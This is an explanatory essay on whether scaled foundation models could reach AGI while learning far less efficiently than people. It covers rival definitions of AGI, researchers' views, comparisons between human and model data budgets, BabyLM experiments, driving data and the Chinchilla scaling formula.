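# Whether foundation models can reach AGI while still learning less efficiently than people

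## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Foundation models are large neural networks that developers train on broad data, mostly text, and then adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Since about 2020, companies have improved these models mainly by scaling, which means using bigger networks, more data and more computing power. Researchers disagree about whether scaling leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine with the breadth of human mental ability. Much of the disagreement concerns how the models learn, which takes a great deal of data. Dwarkesh Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that their training text amounts to close to a million times the language a person meets before adulthood.

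Many researchers now hold some version of a view that joins three claims:

1. Current foundation models, scaled up and trained further, may reach AGI and transform the economy.
2. They will probably not match people at learning from little data, or at generalising from first principles.
3. Superintelligence, a system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, therefore needs something more.

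The word "therefore" relies on an unstated assumption. A model that learns less efficiently than people might still become far better than any person, given enough data and enough copies of itself, or it might discover the missing learning method on its own. Someone could also agree that superintelligence needs a new idea but deny that current models will even reach AGI. So we need to consider the evidence for each claim separately, which requires defining some terms.

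### How developers train a language model

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one set of numbers into another. Its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, and they hold what the network has learned in training. Companies rarely publish how many parameters their best models have. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Nesov guessed at 10 to 20 trillion for the largest models of September 2026.

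Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Software first splits the text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The network represents each token as a list of numbers and revises those lists in each layer. In the characteristic step, called attention, the network computes how relevant every earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their relevance. This way, a pronoun can take on the features of the noun it stands for. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every token that could come next.

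In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token throughout a huge corpus. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The penalty is 0.69 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Over trillions of tokens, the average penalty, or loss, falls so regularly that researchers can fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters and the amount of data.

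A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or finish tasks, so developers next use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, many of them from human experts. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes a complete attempt at a task (a rollout), a grader scores it, and the training algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a second network that has learned people's preferences, or a program that checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code. RL with a checking program is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, companies mainly scaled pretraining from 2020 to 2023, and in 2024 they began to focus on scaling the use of RL to train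 models to write out chains of thought.

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. The model can still pick up a new task from material in its prompt, which is called in-context learning, but it keeps nothing from this after the session unless the surrounding software, called the harness, saves notes and feeds them back. Continual learning would mean keeping new skills without losing old ones. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the publication *Transformer*, compares current models to a driver who must repeat all of driver's education to learn parallel parking. This slightly overstates the problem, since developers can fine-tune a finished model on new material alone, though doing so tends to damage what the model already knew.

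### Sample efficiency and first principles

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Driving is the usual example. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares a teenager's fewer than 100 hours of practice with the millions of hours Waymo's robotaxis have logged. Taken at face value, these figures make the teenager tens of thousands of times more sample-efficient.

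Few people take the comparison with a teenage driver at face value, because the teenager has already spent sixteen years looking at a world full of moving objects. A learner's prior is whatever it knows or assumes before it meets the task. Samuel Knoche, in the LessWrong essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), argues that sample efficiency has no clear meaning until one specifies the prior. The same network can learn much faster when it starts from a good pretrained model than when it starts from random parameters. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI safety and the brain, replied under the essay that the gap remains even in a fair comparison. Byrnes wrote that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. Knoche agreed that some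 ideas are still missing, but he gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm would learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving. That is still far more than 30 hours, and nobody has tried it.

"Sample efficiency" may be a single name for several abilities. Second Thoughts calls it a crude label, and its examples include settling into a new job and spotting the trick in a hard mathematics problem, which have little in common with steering a car. Generalising from first principles is a narrower ability. It means finding the few rules behind a set of cases, or starting from stated rules, and then reasoning correctly about cases unlike any seen before. A child who has understood carrying can add two numbers longer than any in her schoolbook. A model might need an enormous corpus to acquire such an ability and then use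 it well, so evidence that a model needs a lot of data is not necessarily evidence that it reasons poorly.

### Rival definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, only performance matters, so a system can qualify regardless of how much data it was trained on. Its ability to learn more matters only where the work itself requires learning.

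François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed nearly the opposite in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). For Chollet intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and skill by itself is a poor guide to it, because a developer can buy skill with data. In rough form his measure is

(skill reached × difficulty of generalisation) ÷ (priors + experience),

averaged over a range of tasks. Trillions of training tokens go into the denominator. AGI in this sense is a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test for progress towards it.

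*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes a third approach. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests for ten abilities taken from psychologists' standard model of human intelligence, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, and each counts for a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored a little under 60%, with close to zero for storing new long-term memories.

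Whether the view is coherent depends on the definition of AGI. Under Chollet's definition, the first two claims contradict each other, because a model that never learns as efficiently as a person never becomes AGI, however many jobs it can do. Under OpenAI's, they are compatible, because a system could outperform people at most paid work after more training than a person could complete in a lifetime. The profile of Hendrycks and colleagues falls in between. It doesn't penalize inefficient training, but a model cannot reach 100% if it cannot retain what happened last week or work out an unfamiliar rule. People who say that current models may reach AGI while learning worse than humans must therefore mean AGI in something like the economic sense.

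The claim could still be false. If most jobs turn out to consist largely of learning on the job, systems that learn poorly will fail the economic test too. Patel raised this worry in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, using the example of a biologist who had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at dinner with the biologist replied that image classification is a textbook problem for deep learning. Patel thought this missed the point. He argued that human labour is valuable because nobody has to build a special training pipeline for each such small task.

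Company announcements have not settled the matter either. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) observed that this was a historical claim, not a measurement. His verdict was "proto-AGI". He thought the public evidence showed a major advance in agency and rapid learning but did not yet show superiority at most economically valuable work.

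The meaning of "superintelligence" has drifted in a similar way. Nesov complains that people have begun to use it for reliable competence somewhat above the human level, when it should mean being qualitatively more capable than humanity. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) use "domain-specific superintelligence" to mean superhuman performance within one field, which they hope to get from small specialist models working together. Chess programs have been superhuman at chess for decades. The claim that superintelligence needs something more is about general superintelligence.

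### Who holds which part

The best-known statement that models learn badly comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models did very well on hard tests but their economic effect lagged far behind. For example, a coding model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second bug, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

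Sutskever suspected that companies choose RL tasks that resemble the public tests because they want good results at launch, and that the resulting skill does not carry over to other tasks. He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He said the models are like the first student, but to an even greater degree.

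Sutskever also answered the objection that evolution gave people a head start. He accepted it for vision and movement, but argued that mathematics and coding are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If people learn these robustly too, they probably have "better machine learning, period". This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because mathematics may well draw on much older faculties for space, quantity and language. Sutskever left open the possibility that human neurons do more computing than researchers assume, which would make the human method harder to copy. He said he had ideas about the missing principle but declined to describe them. He thought part of the answer is that a teenage driver senses immediately how badly the drive is going, whereas simple RL gives no signal until the attempt is over. He expected earlier feedback to make training faster, but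 did not think it would fix the underlying weak generalisation.

His view of scaling was milder than some headlines suggested. He said another hundredfold increase would make a difference but would not transform everything, and he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling that was giving way to an age of research. He soon added on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but "something important" would still be missing. He also argued that the term AGI had overshot, because if it means knowing how to do everything, a human being, who relies on continual learning, is not an AGI. The superintelligence he has in mind resembles a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and can be sent to learn any job. If superintelligence means a superb learner, it follows almost by definition that poor learners need something more, but that conclusion still needs an argument if the term means a system with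 superhuman results.

Patel's own position in the June 2026 essay comes close to the combined view. He doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in training over the last few years and credits most of their progress to more and better data. He also thinks this hardly matters for much office work. Companies can train models directly on the common tasks of an accountant or analyst, and one expensive round of training then serves billions of sessions. Developers can therefore be "ludicrously inefficient in training them and still be wildly in the green", whereas a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before writing competent code would never be worth educating. But he would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026, because their work keeps raising problems far from the training data. His forecast is of great economic value, but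 it falls short of AGI in OpenAI's sense.

A comment under Knoche's essay gives the fullest version of all three claims together. The commenter expects companies to reach AGI with their current way of building language models, at some point as the models grow from ten trillion parameters to a quadrillion. RLVR would let the models learn usefully despite their inefficiency. Without a further breakthrough, the result would be "a hobbled kind of AGI that's slow at learning deep skills", so it would not lead quickly to superintelligence. The commenter adds that the breakthrough could come at any time and reach the largest models within a year, much as RLVR did during 2025.

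Nesov argues similarly and explains why the learning would be slow. He expects language models to automate the routine engineering of their own successors, a form of recursive self-improvement. The process as a whole could acquire any skill by training the next model to have it, and in that sense would be an AGI. But the crucial learning would happen only between releases, which take a long time to make. On this account, the process would half meet even Chollet's definition, because its learning would be general but slow.

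Several researchers reject the claim that current models may reach AGI. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, is quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. In VentureBeat's *Thinking Machines challenges OpenAI's AI scaling strategy*, a researcher at Thinking Machines says that current methods will not suffice at any scale. Some of this opposition depends on how AGI is defined. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page from Wellesley College, argues that AGI is not close because a general intelligence would learn efficiently and language models do not. That argument is sound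 under Chollet's definition but does not apply to the economic one. Belova and colleagues raise an objection that applies to the economic definition too. They hold that the models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, which come with rigorous abstractions ready-made, and an economy contains many other fields.

Knoche is the main opponent of the claim about learning. He thinks most of the apparent gap in learning efficiency comes from unfair comparisons, from artificial networks being smaller than the brain, and from techniques that developers have not yet applied to language models. He expects most of the remaining gains to require extra computing power. He wrote partly against Byrnes, who proposes in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is an undiscovered and fairly simple "core of intelligence". Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, sees the same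 gap as Byrnes and concludes from it that AGI is nowhere near.

Transformer concedes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and describes the belief that scaling cannot reach superintelligence as a hunch. The leading companies accept that a research problem remains, but according to Patel, they plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers fix sample efficiency. Nesov once argued that an AI would only need to be a competent engineer, working by trial and error, to build superintelligence. He now thinks AI will probably improve itself for years without reaching superintelligence, which could still arrive suddenly after that.

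## How much data people and models learn from

### Counting words

Patel's estimate of a nearly millionfold gap, from his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Someone awake for 15 hours a day would take in 30,000 words a day, 11 million a year, and about 200 million by the age of 18. He estimates that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion is 100,000 times the human total, and 200 trillion is a million times. Published figures are near the low end of his range. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion.

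The human figure in this ratio is uncertain. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (Popescu-Belis, 2026) says that children in their first years hear at most a few thousand words a day, perhaps a tenth of Patel's rate. Home recordings give figures closer to Patel's. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) counted roughly 10 million words a year around one American infant, or 27,000 a day, but that count includes all speech near the child, and nobody knows how much of it she attended to. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, the gap between people and models is up to ten times wider than Patel's rate implies.

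A bigger difficulty is that the two learners end up knowing different things. A frontier model is trained on text about law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages, while someone who has met 200 million words speaks one or two languages and knows a few subjects well. The extra text even seems to improve the model's grammar. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews tests on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", where "holds" must agree with "man" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet". In early tests, transformers scored below chance on these sentences. Andrew Lampinen then noticed that the human volunteers had received instructions and the models hadn't. With two example sentences in the prompt, a 7-billion-parameter model did at least as well as people, and a 70-billion-parameter model beat them on almost every type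 of sentence.

The raw ratio of words therefore overstates the gap in sample efficiency by an unknown amount. Lappin still finds that the models mostly learn and generalise less efficiently than people in reasoning tasks.

### Adding the senses

Children learn from what they see as well as from words. In slides for a 2024 lecture at Harvard, LeCun estimated that a young child takes in far more information through the eyes than a language model gets from its training text. He multiplied the number of fibres in the optic nerves by the rate at which each carries information and by the time the child has spent awake. He assumed 10 bytes a second for each fibre, which is probably too high. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Koch and colleagues used recordings from guinea pig retinas to estimate that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. A human retina has about a million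 output fibres, so each carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so the second adds little information.

The table carries both versions forward to the age of 12.

| Step | LeCun's assumptions | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per fibre | 80 bits a second | 10 bits a second |
| Fibres per eye | 1 million | 1 million |
| Allowance for the second eye | × 2 | × 1.2 |
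| Total rate | 160 million bits a second | 12 million bits a second |
| Waking time to age 12 | 200 million seconds | 200 million seconds |
| Visual input | 4,000 terabytes | 300 terabytes |
| Text corpus | 10 trillion tokens at 16 bits: 20 terabytes | 40 trillion tokens at 4 bits: 20 terabytes |
| Ratio of sight to text | 200 | 15 |

LeCun measured his text corpus by the disk space it takes up. The corrected version counts only the information in the text, about one bit per letter, but uses a larger, more recent corpus, so the two text figures are equal. Adding hearing, touch and the sense of movement might double the child's total.

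Even the figure of fifteen probably overstates how much data the child gets, because the estimate for sight leaves in most of the repetition from one second to the next, while the estimate for text takes repetition out. The comparison also ignores the images and video that many frontier models train on. Patel puts a person's whole sensory input up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far below a frontier corpus. That can be consistent with the estimate for sight, because at 100 billion tokens, each token would stand for more than 20,000 bits from the retina. Whether the child has had more data than the model or much less depends on how much of what the eye sends counts as new, and nobody has a good measure of that.

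Blind and deafblind people are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that directly need the missing sense. Byrnes guesses that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, so if people learned efficiently because of the quantity of their sensory data, those blind from birth should be at a severe disadvantage. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are still fully general intelligences. This is strong evidence against any account in which hundreds of terabytes of visual data make up for the trillions of words that models train on and people never encounter.

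A modest amount of the right experience may matter more than the volume. A deafblind child, for example, still handles objects, moves about and gets responses from other people. Technology Networks' *Toddlers Still Learn Language Faster Than AI* describes a framework by Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and her colleagues, which attributes children's advantage to this kind of active engagement through several senses at once. A child can also seek out what she doesn't yet understand, whereas a model in pretraining is trained on the text it is given.

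### What evolution can have supplied

The missing data may come from our ancestors' experience, with evolution as the pretraining and childhood as only the fine-tuning, but the size of the genome limits how much we could have inherited this way. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to record, so the genome holds about 0.75 gigabytes. Patel argues that a frontier model's parameters, which fill terabytes, could not fit in the genome. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, which assumes a whole byte per letter, so the smaller figure strengthens his argument.

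The genome is also too small to store the brain's connections. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and storing one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, more than 16,000 times what the genome can hold. Most of what distinguishes an adult's wiring from a random network must therefore come from growth and experience.

This rules out inheriting a large store of facts, but people could still inherit some knowledge. A short rule can set many connections at once, just as a few lines of code can draw an elaborate pattern, so a newborn brain could start with compact expectations, such as that objects still exist when hidden. Joshua Tenenbaum, who studies human learning computationally, holds a similar view. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, he says that AI systems can start very dumb and become very smart, whereas "humans are intelligent from the start" and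 build on what they already understand.

Besides starting weights, evolution could have supplied the brain's architecture (which regions connect to which), its drives, and the rules by which experience changes a synapse. These could all fit in a small genome, just as the code that defines a language model and its training is tiny compared with the finished weights. Patel thinks they make up most of evolution's contribution.

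If people inherit knowledge from evolution, comparing them with a network that starts from random numbers is unfair, and a pretrained model may already have caught up. If they inherit a better way of learning, the evolutionary explanation supports the claim that models lack one. Such a method could be small and still hard to find, since it took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce. Patel also doubts that inherited knowledge can explain why models stay inefficient after pretraining. He says an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to pick up another programming language, but a pretrained model still needs the work of a great many experts for each new skill.

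In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues tested how much people rely on what they already know, whatever its origin, by removing familiar cues from a simple platform game one kind at a time. They turned recognisable objects into plain blocks, scattered distracting blocks around, covered the background in textures that hid which surfaces would bear weight, made things that worked alike look different, and rotated the game so that gravity pulled sideways. Most of these changes slowed players substantially. Masking the main cues about objects together raised the time to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising moves.

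Changing how the ladders looked barely affected a reinforcement-learning agent playing a smaller version of the game, because it had no prior knowledge of ladders. It slowed down only when objects that worked the same way no longer looked the same. So prior knowledge accounted for at least a tenfold difference in human speed, and even the hardest version left players with their eyesight, sense of space and grasp of cause and effect. But the players were adults, so the experiment can't separate what they were born with from what they had learned. It also doesn't show that an ordinary network would learn as fast as a person if it had the same knowledge.

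### Models on a child's ration of words

A more direct test is to give a model no more language than a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly research competition, allows 100 million words of training data in its main track and 10 million in a smaller one. Its first report, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), states that children acquire language from under 100 million words, while large models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times more and still do worse than people on many tests.

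*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the third round, which drew 32 models. The organisers also capped repetition, so a model could go through its 100 million words only ten times. Learning grammar took surprisingly little data. One test, BLiMP, shows a model pairs of sentences that differ slightly and checks whether it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. On this test, some of the small models came close to a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama.

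The models did far worse on other tests. They were close to chance on basic knowledge of the world, and scored below both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Another study in the same round found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, such as staying relevant.

The organisers hoped to simplify their tests by replacing fine-tuning with prompts, but found that in-context learning did not emerge reliably from so little data. Earlier work had found that the attention circuits behind it form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than ten times what Patel's 18-year-old has encountered. People who defend the efficiency of large models often point out that they can pick up a new notation from one example. With current methods, though, a model must train on more language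 than a childhood contains before it can learn that quickly.

Entrants have tried to make the training more childlike, with little success so far. Ordering the material from easy to hard, the most popular approach, has not produced the best models. In the main track, the previous year's winning design, entered by the organisers as a baseline, scored 43.5 on the combined average, while the best new entry scored 39.0. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), no entry that learned from images as well as text had beaten the organisers' baselines, and none that learned by interacting with a teacher model had beaten the best text-only entries. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes models trained on dialogue and then with reinforcement learning. The best of them scored 56% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50% and the baseline scored 72%. The models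 did, however, get better at tracking which objects were in which box.

These failures are only weak evidence against the idea that rich experience makes children efficient learners. A still picture with a caption is a poor substitute for playing with a ball while a parent talks about it, and the organisers suspect that the image data they supplied held entrants back.

Other researchers start from what particular children saw and heard. In a 2024 study at New York University, a child wore a head-mounted camera at intervals for over a year. Washington Square News (2024) reports that the researchers trained a model on 61 hours of the video and 37,486 utterances. It learned to match words with objects, especially common ones such as apples and cribs, but struggled with knives. Evan Kidd, a psycholinguist who was not involved, took the result to show that infants may not need much specialised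 inborn machinery (Science News, *How do babies learn words?*). That seems fair for first nouns, but matching words to pictures is a small part of learning a language.

In a Princeton project that *Science* published in November 2026, Raviv and colleagues recorded 15 families for 12 to 14 hours a day over each child's first 1,000 days. So far they have trained a separate model for each of eight children, starting from random weights and using the 6 to 27 million words spoken around that child. One part of the model learned to divide the sound into 20-millisecond units, and another learned to predict the next unit. The model went through the child's days in order, and at the end of each day it replayed speech from that day and earlier ones, to imitate what the brain is thought to do during sleep.

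After about 12 to 15 months of simulated time, the models could distinguish nearly all the sounds of English. They then learned words at close to the children's pace. At 12 months, the child the paper calls Coral understood 97 words on a standard checklist, and the curve fitted to her model gave 91. Across the eight pairs of child and model, the model's progress differed from the child's by an average of 22 days. When trained on 30% of the recordings, Coral's model learned only 80 of the 649 words on the list, and with 10% it learned none.

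This is good evidence that ordinary home speech contains enough structure for a general-purpose network to find sounds and words in it, but weaker evidence that the network learns as a child does. The team adjusted the learning rate, the amount of replay and the frequency of updates separately for each child, so some of the agreement in timing comes from the fitting. They also trained the model on clean synthetic speech generated from transcripts, without background noise or overlapping voices. They counted a word as known once the model could reliably predict its sounds in context, whereas parents reported whether their child understood it. Coral's model also needed about 25 to 30 passes through each day's speech.

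Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, draws the opposite conclusion from similar amounts of data. In interviews from *MIT Technology Review*, relayed by Wilkins (2026) in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, he says that toddlers produce impressive sentences after 10 to 30 million words. But if you train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on 30 million words, he says, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". The Princeton result is consistent with this, because those models predict speech sounds and do not hold conversations. Together, the experiments suggest that current methods can learn sounds, word forms and much of grammar from a childhood's worth of language. No one has yet used that amount to produce a model that talks and reasons like a five-year-old.

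### Learning to drive

Driving allows a similar comparison outside language. Patel puts a teenager's practice at about 20 hours, and Byrnes puts it at 30. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised system. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is 8 million hours for Waymo and 400 million for Tesla. Waymo's total is roughly 300,000 times the teenager's practice, and Tesla's is more than 10 million times.

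Counting the learner's whole life shrinks the gap. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours, so Waymo's fleet has about 90 times as much experience and Tesla's about 4,000 times. Patel says the difference is still three to four orders of magnitude, which fits Tesla's mileage but not Waymo's. Mileage is a rough guide to training data, because companies don't have to train on every mile and Waymo adds billions of simulated ones. The companies also have a higher target than the learner, since a driverless car must handle hazards that a new driver might not meet for years.

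The network in the car is also far smaller than the driver's brain. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. If we crudely count one synapse as one parameter, a brain with 150 trillion synapses is more than 4,000 times larger. Larger networks generally need less data to reach a given error, so a smaller network needs more miles of driving data to match a larger one.

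Byrnes's challenge already allows for the experience people have before they learn to drive, since it gives a general-purpose algorithm a childhood before its driving lessons. He rejects the replies that the resulting network would merely be too big for a car or too expensive to train. He argues that if such an algorithm existed, somebody would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. That inference is doubtful. A driving system that needs a rack of servers in the boot would be a poor product, so companies would have had little reason to build one even if they knew how.

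Robots are better evidence for Byrnes's view. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while models trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still cannot carry out complex, open-ended tasks with one. The operator has a lifetime of experience using hands, and no model has had anything like that. But a robot arm in a laboratory can draw on a large computer in the next room, so the size of an onboard computer cannot fully explain the gap.

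## Pretraining: whether larger models or better training need less data

Model size may explain part of the gap in language as well as in driving. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with the roughly 5 trillion parameters of a frontier model. On the same crude count of one parameter per synapse, a model twenty times larger than today's might learn from as little data as a person does. Patel thinks it would still need far more, based on a scaling law from 2022.

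### The Chinchilla formula

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models. The models had from 70 million to 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. The team found that one formula fitted the results well:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Researchers call it the Chinchilla formula, after the model the team used it to build. L is a model's loss on text it was not trained on, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the team estimated from its training runs.

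E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite network, which cannot represent every pattern in the language. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite sample of text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink. With the 2022 value of β, 0.28, doubling the data cuts the data term by about 18%, and halving that term takes about twelve times as much data. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

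The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. The best split is the point where a 1% increase in N lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in D. A 1% increase in N removes about α% of the size term, and a 1% increase in D removes about β% of the data term, so at the best split

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β, which means A/N^α = (β/α) × B/D^β.

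### What an infinitely large model would save

Now suppose that the network could be infinitely large. The size term disappears, and the developer can cut the data to some smaller amount D′ until the data term has grown enough to bring the loss back to where it was:

B/D′^β = B/D^β + A/N^α = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Solving for the saving gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the 2022 paper's constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving is a factor of about 8.5. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a chart in that paper, found that the original fit was poor, and estimated α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With their constants, the saving is a factor of about 7. Patel rounds it to 10.

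A saving of this size would do little to close the gap between models and people. It would cut a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, about 100,000 times what a person has heard and read by 18, to between 2 and 3 trillion, still more than 10,000 times the person's total. Patel concludes that "humans are on a different scaling curve altogether".

The figure of 7 or 8.5 applies only to models with the best split between size and data, the Chinchilla ratio. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) observes that developers rarely train the models they deploy at this ratio. They often make them smaller, because small models are cheaper to run. A model that is small for its corpus would gain more from being larger. Applying the formula to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 shows how much this matters, though the results are rough because the constants come from a different corpus.

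| Starting model | Saving from infinite size, 2022 constants | Saving, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Best split of size and data | 8.5 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 5 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 55 | 170 |

So Patel's tenfold limit is about right for a large model and much too low for a small one. Even the 170-fold saving would leave a model needing about 90 billion tokens, more than 400 times what a person encounters by adulthood.

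The formula also predicts that an infinitely large network trained on a human-sized corpus of 200 million tokens would have a loss of 3.6 or 3.7, depending on the constants. A loss of 3.7 corresponds to a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of about 40, which is what a model would get by choosing at random among 40 equally likely tokens. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.

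The formula was fitted to models with at most 16 billion parameters, so its predictions for an infinitely large model may not hold. It adds a term for model size to a term for data, which fitted the tested range well, but larger networks might learn more from each token than a sum allows. Loss is also an awkward measure for comparing models with people, who have never trained to predict the next token and aren't good at it. The more serious limitation is that the formula's constants come from models that saw each piece of text about once. A developer with little text but spare computing power would not train that way.

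### Holding the data fixed

The simplest alternative is to train on the same text in repeated passes, called epochs. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training for up to four epochs was nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text, but the benefit of further epochs fell quickly.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, went further and asked how good a model could get with fixed data and unlimited computing power. They expected this question to become practical because, by the estimates they cite, web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute quadruples. They trained their models on 200 million tokens of web text, which is close to Patel's figure for the language a person encounters by adulthood.

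The usual methods, training for more epochs and making the network larger, soon stopped helping. With too many epochs, the models began to overfit. They learned accidental features of the training text and got worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

The remedy was an old technique called weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it away from zero. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times as much. With stronger weight decay, larger models again performed reliably better, and the loss approached 3.43 as size increased.

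They then trained several models on the same 200 million tokens, each from different random weights and with the text in a different order, and averaged their predictions to form an ensemble. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One theory is that text often contains several clues to what comes next, and separately trained networks each tend to rely on a different one.

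| Recipe | Loss at 200 million tokens | Data saving at the estimated limit | Largest saving actually measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated data and larger models, tuned | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| With strong weight decay | 3.43 (limit) | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| With weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 (limit) | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The data saving is how many times as much data the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. The limits come from curves that the team fitted to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and ensembles of up to five, so the figures in the measured column are more reliable. The team found similar savings when it repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens. Its fitted curves suggest that the savings would persist with more data, but the experiments used far less than 20 trillion tokens.

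The training took a very large amount of computation. The best ensemble had five models of 1.4 billion parameters, and the team's rule of thumb implies that each went through the text 16 times. A single pass through 200 million tokens, with a model of the size recommended in the Chinchilla paper, takes about one ten-thousandth as much computation as training the ensemble. If computing budgets grew fourfold each year, they would take six or seven years to grow by a factor of 10,000.

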